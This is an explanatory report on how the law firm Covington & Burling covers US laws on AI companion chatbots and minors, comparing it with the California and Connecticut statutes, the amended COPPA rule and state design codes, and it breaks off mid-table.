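# Covington &amp; Burling on AI chatbots, minors and online safety law

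## What does Covington publish on chatbots and minors, and for whom?

Covington & Burling is a large law firm, based in Washington, DC, that advises companies on regulation and represents them before agencies, legislatures and courts. Its lawyers also write short articles on new laws, which the firm publishes free on its blogs. Since 2025 these articles have covered companion chatbots (also called AI companions), which are AI systems that give human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. A growing number of US states now regulate the operators of these systems, meaning the people or companies that make them available to users. Many of the new duties concern minors, usually defined as users under 18.

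### The blogs and their authors

Most of the writing appears on three blogs. Inside Privacy covers data protection and cybersecurity; Inside Global Tech covers AI, telecommunications, connected devices and online safety; and Global Policy Watch covers legislation and public policy. Some series run on more than one blog. The firm describes Inside Global Tech's subject matter as "critical to all businesses", whether they develop technology or only use it. It also marks the site "Attorney Advertising", a label that rules for lawyers in New York and elsewhere require on promotional material.

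Two groups of Covington lawyers write about chatbots. In one, Lindsey Tonsager, who chairs the firm's global data privacy and cybersecurity practice, and Jenna Zhang, a privacy lawyer who works on children's and student data, have co-written every recap of minors' privacy law since 2023. Younger colleagues have joined them, Diana Lee in 2023 and 2024 and Natalie Maas since 2025. This group treats chatbots as one more online service that children use.

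The second group works on technology policy and covers chatbots as part of its work on AI legislation. Jennifer Johnson co-chairs the firm's technology industry group. Matthew Shapanka leads its state public policy practice and was once chief counsel to a US Senate committee. Jayne Ponder advises companies on privacy and AI law. They and three colleagues wrote the May 2026 Inside Global Tech post on Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI statute that includes provisions on AI companions.

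This second group publishes a quarterly update on US technology law. The series goes back to at least 2020 and covers AI, self-driving vehicles and internet-connected devices, so chatbots get a small share of the space. The update for the first quarter of 2026, published on Inside Global Tech, lists chatbots as one of several topics of new bills in Congress, along with nonconsensual images and support for small businesses. Inside Global Tech has since published an update for the third quarter of 2026.

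### The legal terms

The United States has no single law on the safety of minors online. Federal law applies nationwide and each state adds its own, so an operator with users across the country has to follow many sets of rules. Congress can override state law on a subject (called preemption), and whether it should do so for AI is currently a political dispute.

The main federal statute is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, applies it through a detailed rule. State laws usually leave enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies. Under Connecticut's SB 5, for example, a breach of the AI companion provisions counts as an unfair or deceptive business practice, and the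 attorney general brings the case. Some statutes also contain a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue. Utah gave parents this right in a 2024 law that requires device manufacturers to turn on a filter against obscene content when a minor uses the device.

Companies and their trade associations often challenge these laws under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A judge who expects the challenge to succeed can issue a preliminary injunction, which blocks the law while the case goes on. Courts have blocked several of the laws that Covington's lawyers have described, at least for a time.

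Most of the newer state laws go well beyond COPPA's age limit, covering teenagers as well as children. Inside Privacy's *State, Federal, and Global Developments in Children's Privacy, Q1 2023* (2023) had already noted bills in Texas and West Virginia that would have extended COPPA's protections up to the age of 18.

Laws differ on what a company must know about a user's age before a duty applies. Under an actual knowledge standard, the duty applies only if the company knows the user's age. Other laws also cover a company that ignored signs of the user's age, and a few require it to find out. Tonsager, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2024*, quoted three different wordings from privacy laws that states passed in a single year. The table compares them with COPPA, two chatbot laws and a Utah social media law.

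| Law | Users protected | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA (federal) | Under 13 | The service targets children, or the operator has actual knowledge |
| California SB 243 (chatbots) | Minors | The operator knows that the user is a minor |
| New Hampshire privacy law | 13 to 15 | The company knows, or willfully disregards, the user's age |
| New Jersey privacy law | 13 to 16 | The company knows, or willfully disregards, the user's age |
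| Connecticut SB 5 (chatbots) | Under 18 | The operator knows, or has reason to believe, that the user is under 18 |
| Maryland privacy law | Under 18 | The company knew or should have known |
| Utah social media law of 2024 | Minors | The company must assess age with at least 95% accuracy; a court blocked the law before it took effect |

The differences matter a good deal for chatbots. A company under a pure actual-knowledge rule has a reason not to ask how old its users are. Not asking protects it less where the test is "reason to believe", because people tell companion chatbots about their school, parents and homework, and a state could argue that the transcripts gave the operator reason to believe they were minors.

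Age assurance, which means finding out a user's age, raises a different problem because a service has to check adults too in order to identify minors. In *Laws to Keep Kids Safe Online Are Causing Legal Entanglements* (2024), an article for Bloomberg Law, Tonsager and her Covington colleague Priya Leeds described how a federal court blocked an Arkansas social media law on this ground. The judge thought the checks would likely deter many adults from opening accounts.

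### How chatbots entered the recaps

The recaps of minors' privacy law are the best record of when Covington's privacy lawyers began to treat chatbots as part of their field. The first, from 2023, is about age-appropriate design codes, which require online services used by minors to be built with minors' privacy and safety in mind. California had passed one, and ten other states had introduced similar bills. The recap also covers Utah's new social media law and the British data protection regulator's guidance for game designers, but it does not mention AI.

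The August 2024 recap of statutes and bills on minors, published on Inside Privacy, mentions "artificial intelligence" only in the authors' biographies. It covers general privacy statutes, design codes, social media, age checks for harmful content and bills in Congress. ChatGPT had been public for more than a year and a half by then, but legislators were still busy with social media.

The July recap from Covington (2025) opens with app store laws, a new kind of statute that requires app stores to verify users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. It then covers social media and design codes, and has no section on chatbots.

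Five months later, the end-of-year recap on Inside Privacy (2025) included a section headed "Regulation of AI Chatbots". It covered three developments from the second half of the year: an FTC inquiry into chatbots that act as companions, California's enactment of SB 243, and a group of bills in Congress. One bill would have tied a minor's account to a parent's and required the parent's consent, while another would have barred minors from AI companions.

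By mid-2026 the heading had become "Regulation of AI Companions" and the list had grown. In Inside Privacy's July recap (2026), Tonsager, Zhang and Maas named nine states whose governors had signed new laws that year: Washington, Oregon, Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa, Georgia, Connecticut, Colorado and Hawaii. They grouped the provisions under disclosure, sexual content, engagement techniques and parental controls, and noted that the laws generally cover AI services designed for companionship. A developer of a general-purpose assistant would have to read each state's definition to see whether its product is covered.

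Covington's lawyers began writing about chatbots after a regulator had opened an inquiry and a large state had passed a law. That order is sensible for a firm that tells clients what they must do. But it makes the recaps a poor source of early warning, and the date a subject first appears in them doesn't show when people began to worry about it.

### What kind of writing this is

Most of the posts are client alerts, brief summaries that a law firm sends out so that businesses learn of a new duty and know whom to call about it. In the Connecticut post, which is typical, the authors give the date of the vote, go through the law's parts with the thresholds and penalties, name the enforcer, and promise further updates. They do not discuss whether the law is wise or how an engineer might comply with it. They list three of the protections for minors as examples, so a compliance team could not work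 from the post alone. One of the three requires an operator to take steps to keep the AI companion from discouraging a user from seeking help from a suitable adult.

Advice is rarer and appears mainly in articles for other publishers. In the Bloomberg Law article, Tonsager and Leeds told companies to determine when they collect children's data, write privacy notices that minors can read, set protective defaults for younger users and delete data they no longer need. They suggested watching the courts on parental consent and age assurance, where judges were striking laws down.

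Opinion is even rarer, and it is mild. In the same article, Covington's lawyers called state requirements "increasingly burdensome" and Maryland's design standards "ambiguous". Covington's July 2025 recap has a heading on "So-Called 'Dark Patterns'", the usual term for interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. A 2026 headline on Inside Privacy went further and called a Colorado bill on algorithmic pricing, which the governor had vetoed, "Overly Broad". Each of these remarks leans toward the view a regulated company would take, but there are few of them and none concerns chatbots.

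### Whose interests the authors represent

The lawyers who write these posts are open about their work for industry. In the biographies under the recaps, Tonsager writes that she advises clients on "strategic and proactive engagement" with the FTC, Congress and state attorneys general over proposed changes to data protection law, and that she represents companies under investigation. Zhang helps clients approach policymakers "to ensure their perspectives are heard". Shapanka's biography on Inside Global Tech says he builds "advocacy infrastructure" that clients can use to influence policy, and that he won a last-minute amendment to a California bill on money transmitters for a financial technology company. Andrew Siegel, who co-wrote the Connecticut post, defends companies in consumer protection cases brought by state attorneys general, the kind of case that a breach of Connecticut's chatbot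 rules would produce.

The quarterly updates serve the same readers. Inside Privacy's *U.S. Tech Legislative, Regulatory & Litigation Update* (2024) noted that some of the developments gave industry a chance to participate and comment.

The biographies seldom name a client, but court reporting shows that Covington represents Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and has a large stake in rules on minors. The litigation concerns whether social media addicts young people. Daily Journal's *Meta reaches settlement before first federal social media addiction bellwether trial* (2026) identifies the firm as Meta's counsel in the federal cases; a bellwether is a test case that shows both sides how juries may react to similar claims. Covington lawyer Paul Schmidt argued for Meta in a test case in Los Angeles, according to Fortune's *Google lawyer on YouTube* (2026), and Daily Journal's *Meta, states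 clash over what is on trial in youth addiction case* (2026) places him at the trial of the states' claims in Oakland in August 2026. Meta then settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general in what Davy (2026), in *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act*, describes as a record deal.

Meta also has a direct interest in chatbot regulation. When the FTC opened its inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, it ordered Meta, Instagram, Alphabet, Character Technologies, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to provide information. The orders were part of a study, which need not be tied to a particular enforcement case. Covington's documented work for Meta concerns social media. The firm defends Meta in court while its privacy lawyers write online about Meta's legal duties, but this is not evidence that Meta or any other client has shaped a blog post.

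Covington has a strong incentive to describe the statutes accurately, because understating a legal duty would expose its clients to fines. It has less incentive to be accurate about whether a law is too vague or too costly, or about whether chatbots harm children, a question the recaps do not try to answer.

### What to check elsewhere

The posts are most useful as an index. They show quickly that a law exists, roughly what it covers and who enforces it, and the recaps set it beside related laws. Readers need the statute itself for the details. Inside Privacy's July 2026 recap covers AI companions under four headings. Under three of them, it says that "most" or "many" states impose a duty but does not name the states; it goes state by state only for parental controls. It also gives no starting dates for the chatbot laws, though it does for several of the app store laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson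 (2026) give the chatbot dates in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*: the laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

Their count of twelve also shows a gap in Covington's recap. Covington's nine states, plus California and New York, which legislated in 2025, make eleven. The missing state is Rhode Island, which Eichen and Leong (2026) had already included in a June list in *Chatbot laws*. The recap may omit it because it covers only laws on minors' use of AI companions, but a company that took the recap for a complete list of chatbot laws would overlook a state.

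Old posts also stay online after the law changes, so a developer who reads only an older one can get the current law wrong. The Connecticut post describes a bill that the governor was expected to sign; he signed it on May 27, 2026. In November 2024, Tonsager and Leeds reported that a federal court had found Ohio's parental consent law for social media unconstitutional. By July 2026, Tonsager, Zhang and Maas were reporting that an appeals court had lifted the block on the law.

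## What do the companion chatbot laws require?

### California's SB 243

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, was the first chatbot statute to appear in Covington's recaps of minors' privacy law. New York had passed a similar law earlier that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). SB 243 requires operators to give a clear notice that the chatbot is AI, according to a brief summary in Inside Privacy's end-of-year recap. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also tell the minor that the chatbot is AI, remind the minor every three hours to take a break, and take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit content.

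The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), as enacted, contains all of these duties, but two are narrower than Covington's summary suggests. Operators must give the general notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. The duty on sexual content covers "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" and a chatbot "directly stating" that the minor should engage in such conduct. Written sexual role play that never tells the minor to do anything appears to fall outside this duty.

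Covington's lawyers left out several other parts of the law. An operator may let a chatbot engage with users of any age only if the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also publish the protocol's details. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made and what protocols they use. Operators must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

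The most expensive omission for a client is SB 243's private right of action, which lets anyone injured by a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. SB 243 doesn't require third-party audits; California added that requirement in a separate law a year later.

When he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred operators from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, engage in sexually explicit talk or cause certain other harms. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might end up banning minors from these products altogether. The bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they halted it after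 other child safety groups criticized the measure and the decision to go around the legislature. Legislators then used the measure's framework in two bills.

### Adam's Law

One of those bills, SB 1119, became Adam's Law on September 10, 2026, two months after Covington's mid-year recap. The other, AB 2023, went to the inactive file in August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023*. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

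SB 243 gave operators duties toward minors only if they knew the users were minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that under the new law, operators must either determine every user's age, starting from the age signals that operating systems and app stores supply, or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Most of those protections start on July 1, 2027. They include default settings that only a parent can change and a long list of things the chatbot must not do with a child.

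The final text, reproduced in *SB 1119* (2026) by the legislative tracking service GovBuddy, also regulates how companies develop chatbots. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children, describe how it tested for them, and take steps to reduce any it finds. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. An outside auditor must check compliance by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that, although operators with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

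Under the statute, if a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator may either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. Lecher reported a stricter rule, that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

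Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors without setting a later date for the deletion. California statutes normally take effect on January 1, so those duties would lapse at the start of 2027, while most of their replacements begin that July. In between, this part of California law would require no break reminders for minors and no special measures on sexual content, though the suicide protocol would stay in force. SB 300, which would amend the same section, was before an Assembly committee in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*, so operators should check the current code before relying on the gap.

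Families will find it harder to sue under Adam's Law than under SB 243. SB 243 sets a minimum of $1,000 per violation, but Adam's Law allows a child or parent to sue only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek more, up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

### The other states

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September, twelve states had chatbot laws: the nine in Inside Privacy's July recap, plus California, New York and Rhode Island. Tobey and colleagues at the law firm DLA Piper note that New York and Rhode Island impose no extra duties for minors, which may explain why a recap about minors left out Rhode Island.

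New York's law may have changed since Tobey and colleagues published their comparison on September 1. In July, Covington's lawyers reported that a bill against "unsafe AI companion features" for minors had passed the legislature and gone back to the state Senate, but it had evidently not become law by September 1. A company with users in New York would need to check whether it has become law since.

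All twelve laws require disclosure that the chatbot is AI, the first of the four elements in Covington's recap. Tobey and colleagues single out Washington's law as the strictest because operators must prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors. Connecticut's enacted law also applies this rule to all users.

Most states require "reasonable measures" against sexual content for minors, while Colorado requires "technically feasible measures" against certain explicit material. In August, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules listing what his office would consider when judging compliance, including how well an operator tests its safeguards, monitors them and documents the results. No other state has comparable guidance, so the Colorado rules may influence how regulators elsewhere interpret similar wording.

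The engagement provisions cover techniques that keep a minor talking, such as offering points or rewards, and responses that foster emotional dependence. Colorado requires operators to take reasonable measures against "formulating, structuring, or optimizing" a response that simulates emotional dependence. That wording could apply to how a developer trains its model as well as how it filters the output.

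The states differ most clearly on parental controls. Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa will require operators to give parents tools to manage the accounts of children under 13, and of older minors where the risks warrant it. Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado will require these tools for all users under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require operators to estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable" methods, though Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content.

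All twelve laws require a crisis protocol, and many prohibit offering a chatbot without one, but Covington's four headings omit this requirement. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. The enacted texts of California's SB 243 and Connecticut's SB 5 both refer to clinical practice or evidence-based methods, although Tobey and colleagues describe Oregon and Hawaii as the only states whose protocols do so.

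### Connecticut's SB 5 in detail

Inside Global Tech's May 2026 post covers Connecticut's SB 5 at greater length than the recaps cover any other chatbot law. The Connecticut General Assembly enacted the bill as *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), and its chatbot sections take effect on January 1, 2027.

Section 5 protects users of all ages. The AI companion must have a protocol that detects clear signs of suicide risk, self-harm or imminent violence and refers the user to help. If the user shows such signs again after a referral, the next referral must follow clinical best practices. Covington's post omits this requirement. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human.

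Section 6 applies if the operator knows, or has reason to believe, that the user is under 18. It requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent a list of chatbot behaviors. Covington's three examples all concern encouraging harm or discouraging the user from seeking help, but the items it leaves out would change a product more. One is any "romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction", which is much broader than the restriction in California's SB 243. Another is a set of eight manipulative techniques for prolonging use, including excessive praise, simulated loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave, encouraging the user to keep things from parents, and presenting a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship.

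The chatbot sections do not define "industry standards". According to Tobey and colleagues, organizations including the Better Business Bureau and the Partnership on AI are still developing voluntary standards. Operators therefore have to meet standards in January that may not have been written yet.

Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* (2026) and Tobey and colleagues instead report that Connecticut forbids offering a companion to a minor if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion is capable of certain harms. Those words are not in the enacted Section 6. They resemble California's vetoed AB 1064 and probably come from an earlier draft. A foreseeability test would make an operator answerable for what its chatbot might do, whereas the enacted law requires the operator to have adequate measures in place.

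The firms also disagree about who can sue over the provisions on minors. Covington's post names the attorney general as the enforcer, and Sidley reports that the law has no private right of action. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports a private right of action in its introduction but later states that the attorney general has exclusive authority.

Covington and Sidley are right. Under Section 6, a violation is an unfair or deceptive trade practice, and the provision "shall be enforced solely by the Attorney General". The confusion may come from Section 5, which also states that the state's usual provision for private suits over unfair practices does not apply and that nothing in the section creates a private right of action. Section 6 includes neither statement. A plaintiff could argue that legislators left them out on purpose, but a court is unlikely to accept that reading because it would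 make the word "solely" meaningless.

### Which chatbots do the laws cover?

Covington states in one sentence, without giving reasons, that the state laws generally cover services designed for companionship. Other lawyers read several of the definitions more broadly.

Suppose a 15-year-old uses a general-purpose assistant that remembers past conversations. She has told it her age, and she talks to it every night for company.

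California's definition covers an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. It exempts a bot "used only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. Connecticut's definition requires only human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship, and does not mention social needs. Connecticut exempts chatbots that serve only business, educational or similar purposes, provided nobody markets them as companions. It also exempts a company that supplies a model to others and does not alone decide how the model reaches users. Tobey and colleagues report still broader wording in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, whose laws cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". They include Connecticut in this group,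 but its enacted definition is different.

On the narrow reading, these laws don't cover the girl's assistant because its developer built it for general tasks. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for legislators considering Adam's Law, supports this reading by describing companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" to provide emotional support, simulate relationships and meet social needs. Adam's Law borrows SB 243's definition, so the analysis is relevant to both laws. Courts sometimes consult such documents when a statute is ambiguous.

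Under the broad reading, coverage depends on what the assistant can do. Before Newsom signed SB 243, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the bill could cover business chatbots that people can also use socially, such as a "study buddy" on a learning platform. The law firm ZwillGen concluded that SB 243 appears to apply whenever a system can serve a user's social or emotional needs. Sidley's lawyers expect Connecticut's rules to affect "many market LLMs" as well as dedicated companion bots.

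The broad reading fits the words better. "Capable of" refers to what a system can do, and the girl's nightly visits are evidence that this one can meet social needs. Neither California's definition nor Connecticut's depends on the developer's purpose. Connecticut's legislators mentioned marketing only as a condition of an exemption. The origin of Adam's Law also supports the broad reading, since Adam Raine used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. An operator that relies on the narrow reading risks being wrong about every minor who uses its product as this girl does.

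If the laws do cover her assistant, the operator's duties depend on the state and the date.

| Subject | California now (SB 243) | California from July 2027 (Adam's Law) | Connecticut from January 2027 (SB 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that it is AI | Every three hours of continuing use | Periodically in long conversations, in language suited to a child | Hourly or always visible, if a reasonable person would take it for a human |
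| Sexual or romantic content | Measures against sexual images and against telling her to engage in sexual conduct | Measures against obscene material and simulated romantic interest | Measures against any romantic, erotic or sexual interaction |
| Memory of past conversations | No rule | Off unless a parent turns it on | No rule |
| Time limits | Break reminder every three hours | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this | Tools for her and her parents to manage screen time |
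| Emotional reliance | No rule | Measures against encouraging it | Measures against prompting her to return for emotional support |

SB 243 would do little for a minor who tells a chatbot her age and talks to it for two hours a night. She would never see the three-hour reminder. The law's duties toward minors also depend on whether the operator knows the user's age, and it is debatable whether telling a chatbot counts as telling the company that runs it. Under Connecticut's "reason to believe" standard, the company's defense that it didn't know her age would be much weaker.

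None of these laws bans the assistant from keeping her company. Adam's Law would change the product most, because it turns off the memory that lets the assistant continue each night from where it stopped. From the age of 16, an operator may provide memory by default if it has effective safeguards against the memory weakening its child safety measures. An operator might argue that an assistant with its memory off cannot sustain a relationship and so is no longer a companion chatbot. That argument looks weak as long as a parent can switch the memory back on, because the definition depends on what the system can do.

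## What do children's privacy and design laws add for a chatbot developer?

A chatbot not covered by any companion chatbot law can still fall under laws on children's data, online service design and app stores. Covington's recaps describe the state design and app store laws in some detail but leave out the largest recent change to the federal rule on children's data.

### The amended COPPA rule

On April 22, 2025, the FTC published its first amendments to the COPPA rule since 2013. They took effect that June, and companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of them. Covington's lawyers have written three recaps since then, but none describes the amendments. Inside Privacy's end-of-year recap mentions the rule once, as a subject of the FTC's chatbot inquiry.

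Under COPPA, an operator must notify a parent and obtain "verifiable" consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information. Personal information includes anything a child reveals about himself or his parents, once the operator combines it with an identifier such as a name or email address, so a chat log tied to an account will usually qualify.

The change that matters most to AI developers is in the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which requires operators to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A disclosure is integral if the operator needs it to provide what the user asked for. The rule does not treat disclosure "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" as integral. A chatbot company could therefore send a child's question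 to an outside model supplier to get an answer without the separate consent, but would need that consent before the supplier could train on the question. The company cannot make access to the chatbot depend on that consent.

The FTC's statement on AI training concerns data that goes to third parties. If an operator trains its own model on children's conversations, the parent's general consent therefore seems to be enough, as long as the notice names that purpose. But even with a parent's consent, an operator may not require a child to disclose more than is reasonably necessary for an activity.

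The definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, which are numerical templates of a voice. The FTC had proposed to cover all data derived from a voice, but dropped the proposal because some of that data cannot identify anyone. Software that turns speech into text without building a template of the speaker would probably fall outside the biometric provision, though a recording of a child's voice is still personal information.

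The amended rule also expressly forbids operators from keeping children's data indefinitely. They must publish a retention policy that states why they collect the data, the business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it. They also need a written security program, with an employee in charge, risk assessments, regular tests and a yearly review. Any company that receives the data must give written assurances that it will protect the data.

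The rule does much less to regulate the conversation itself. The FTC proposed limiting prompts that encourage children to keep using a service, but withdrew the proposal because it might conflict with the statute and the First Amendment. When the agency asked about other engagement techniques, one nonprofit urged it to address AI chatbots. The agency received few comments, which disagreed with each other, and left the rule as it was.

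Age checks posed a separate problem because an operator might have to collect a child's photograph to learn that the user was a child, and it could not lawfully do so without a parent's consent. The FTC refused to make an exception in 2025 but changed its position in a policy statement on February 25, 2026. Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026) calls the statement a first step toward resolving the conflict.

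In its COPPA policy statement, the FTC promises not to take action against operators that collect data without parental consent in order to determine age. To qualify, an operator must use the data only for that purpose, delete it promptly, keep it secure, explain the practice in its privacy policy and choose a method that is likely to be reasonably accurate. It must also vet any outside firm that handles the data and comply with the rest of the COPPA rule. The FTC can withdraw the promise at any time. It also warns that a check that identifies a user as 11 gives the operator actual knowledge that the user is a child, so an operator that checks ages must be ready to act on the result.

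### A talking toy

Suppose a company sells a toy robot with a voice chatbot, and a nine-year-old talks to it. COPPA applies even if the company does not know the child's age, because the toy is for children. Baker McKenzie reported some years ago that the FTC had updated its guidance to include connected toys that collect voice recordings. The 2026 promise on age checks excludes services aimed primarily at children, so it does not help this company.

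The rule doesn't require parental consent when an operator uses an audio file only to respond to a child's specific request and deletes it immediately afterward. This exception applies if the boy asks how far away the moon is, the toy answers, and the company immediately deletes the recording. The company must still describe the practice in its online notice.

Many AI toys seem to do more than this. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* reports that the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested four and found that one kept recording for ten seconds after the user stopped speaking and another recorded all the time. A co-author of the PIRG report told NPR that such toys may also collect names, birth dates and the names of favorite friends (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), based on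 tests of three toys, rates the overall risk "unacceptable".

The exception applies only if the operator collects no other personal information with the recording. It does not cover a toy that stores the boy's name, and it probably does not cover one that records him when he has not asked for anything. In those cases the company needs a parent's consent, which could also cover a voiceprint that lets the toy distinguish him from his sister. If the model supplier wants the recordings for training, the parent must agree to that separately, and can refuse without losing the use of the toy. The company may obtain consent by text message, with a follow-up to confirm it, only if it discloses the boy's data solely to its own service providers.

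A toy's memory is harder to reconcile with the rule. A companion toy becomes more appealing as it learns about the child, but the company must set a time for deleting that information. The FTC would accept a fixed period after the child last used the toy, if the company has a business reason for keeping the information that long.

The company also has to monitor the code that other firms supply. According to Davis Polk (2026), in September 2025 the robot toy maker Apitor Technology settled FTC allegations that it had let third-party software in its app collect children's data without notice or consent.

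A company could do all of this correctly and still sell a toy that tells the boy it will be lonely when he stops playing. Some of the chatbot laws directly address such messages, if the toy meets their definitions.

### Age-appropriate design codes

Inside Privacy's 2024 recap compared Maryland's new design code with California's, the first in the country. Maryland's did not require companies to check ages, and its impact assessments, which report on a product's risks to children, focused on "data management or processing practices". Covington's lawyers don't explain these differences, but a court had already blocked California's code, and Maryland's legislators may have wanted to avoid the same result.

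Covington's July 2025 recap groups new laws in five more states under this name. It lists Arkansas but does not describe what that state's code requires. The table shows what the recap reports about the other four.

| State | Default settings and contact | Engagement features | Impact assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Limits on contact with other users | Social media platforms may not use features that significantly extend minors' use | Required, with a plan to reduce heightened risks |
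| Montana | Limits on contact with other users | Same ban, but users of 13 and over, or the parents of younger children, can consent | Required where minors face a heightened risk of harm |
| Nebraska | Most protective privacy settings by default; limits on contact | Minors can opt out of infinite scroll, algorithmic feeds and in-game purchases | None described |
| Vermont | Most protective privacy settings by default; limits on contact | No push notifications at certain times | None described |

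Covington's lawyers add that the codes now commonly ban selling minors' data or using it for targeted advertising, though the rules vary by state. Connecticut, for example, bans using teenagers' data for targeted advertising. In such states, a chatbot company that plans to sell advertising would have to keep what minors tell the chatbot out of its ad targeting.

South Carolina's code, which took effect on February 5, 2026, is the first to require an independent audit every year, with a public report, according to Inside Privacy's July 2026 recap. California's Adam's Law also requires audits of chatbots, but only every two years. The recap does not explain what South Carolina's auditors must examine.

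Whether a code covers a chatbot depends more on who uses it and how the company handles data than on whether it acts as a companion. According to the Ninth Circuit in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), California's code applies to online products that children are likely to access. Maryland's test is similar. A general-purpose assistant that teenagers use for homework could meet that test even if it doesn't act as a companion.

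Connecticut and Montana put their rules into their general privacy statutes, so a chatbot company already subject to those statutes should also check the provisions on minors. Covington describes the two states' limits on engagement features as rules for social media platforms, but a chatbot company should read the statutory definitions before assuming it is exempt.

Whether the Nebraska and Vermont laws cover a chatbot depends on how each defines a covered platform or business, which the recap does not explain. Some of their rules would fit a chatbot better than others. A rule on infinite scroll would not affect an ordinary text chat, which has none. But Vermont's notification rule seems designed to stop conduct such as a companion app messaging a teenager at midnight to say it misses her.

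### The free-speech challenge

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued to stop California's code, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by making members censor for the state (Reuters, 2026). The argument was strongest against the impact assessments, because a company that must report on how its service might harm children, and then reduce the danger, has a reason to remove lawful material for everyone. On the first appeal, in 2024, the Ninth Circuit found that the assessment requirement probably compelled speech.

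Defenders of children's design codes reply that the codes mainly regulate data and design. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes California's contested provisions as essentially requiring companies to collect less data, limit its use and avoid manipulation. This argument works well for default privacy settings but is weaker for a chatbot, whose product is words. A rule against manipulative design could require changes to what the chatbot says, and an operator could argue that this restricts speech.

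The Ninth Circuit ruled again on March 12, 2026, and narrowed the injunction. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the court held that NetChoice had not justified blocking the code's definition of covered services or its age estimation rule. It kept the challenged limits on data use and "dark patterns" blocked because their wording was probably too vague. Holland & Knight (2026) note that the ruling also revived the requirement to give children the most protective privacy settings by default. They add that the code may stay unenforced for some time because the state agreed to a temporary pause when NetChoice previously renewed its challenge.

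In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026) reads the litigation as a guide for other states. She is a Common Sense Media adviser who filed a brief supporting California. Holland & Knight expects the opposite effect, because other states' codes contain some of the terms the court found vague. EPIC responds that Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoided those terms.

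Maryland's law looks more open to challenge. According to Covington's 2024 recap, it requires companies to ensure the "best interests of children" when they design products, and EPIC identifies similar wording as part of the problem with California's law. South Carolina's published audits may avoid the vagueness problem but still face the compelled-speech objection, since they too lead to public statements about a company's own service.

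The July 2026 recap lists the year's new design codes but doesn't mention the March ruling. The recaps' most recent statement about California's code is therefore from July 2025, when they reported that a court had blocked it. A chatbot developer who relied on that statement would not know that the code's rules on age estimation and default settings could come back.

### Age signals from app stores and operating systems

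Many of these duties depend on what a company knows about a user's age, and companies will receive that information under a newer group of laws. Inside Privacy's July 2026 recap distinguishes two models.

| | App-store model | Operating-system model |
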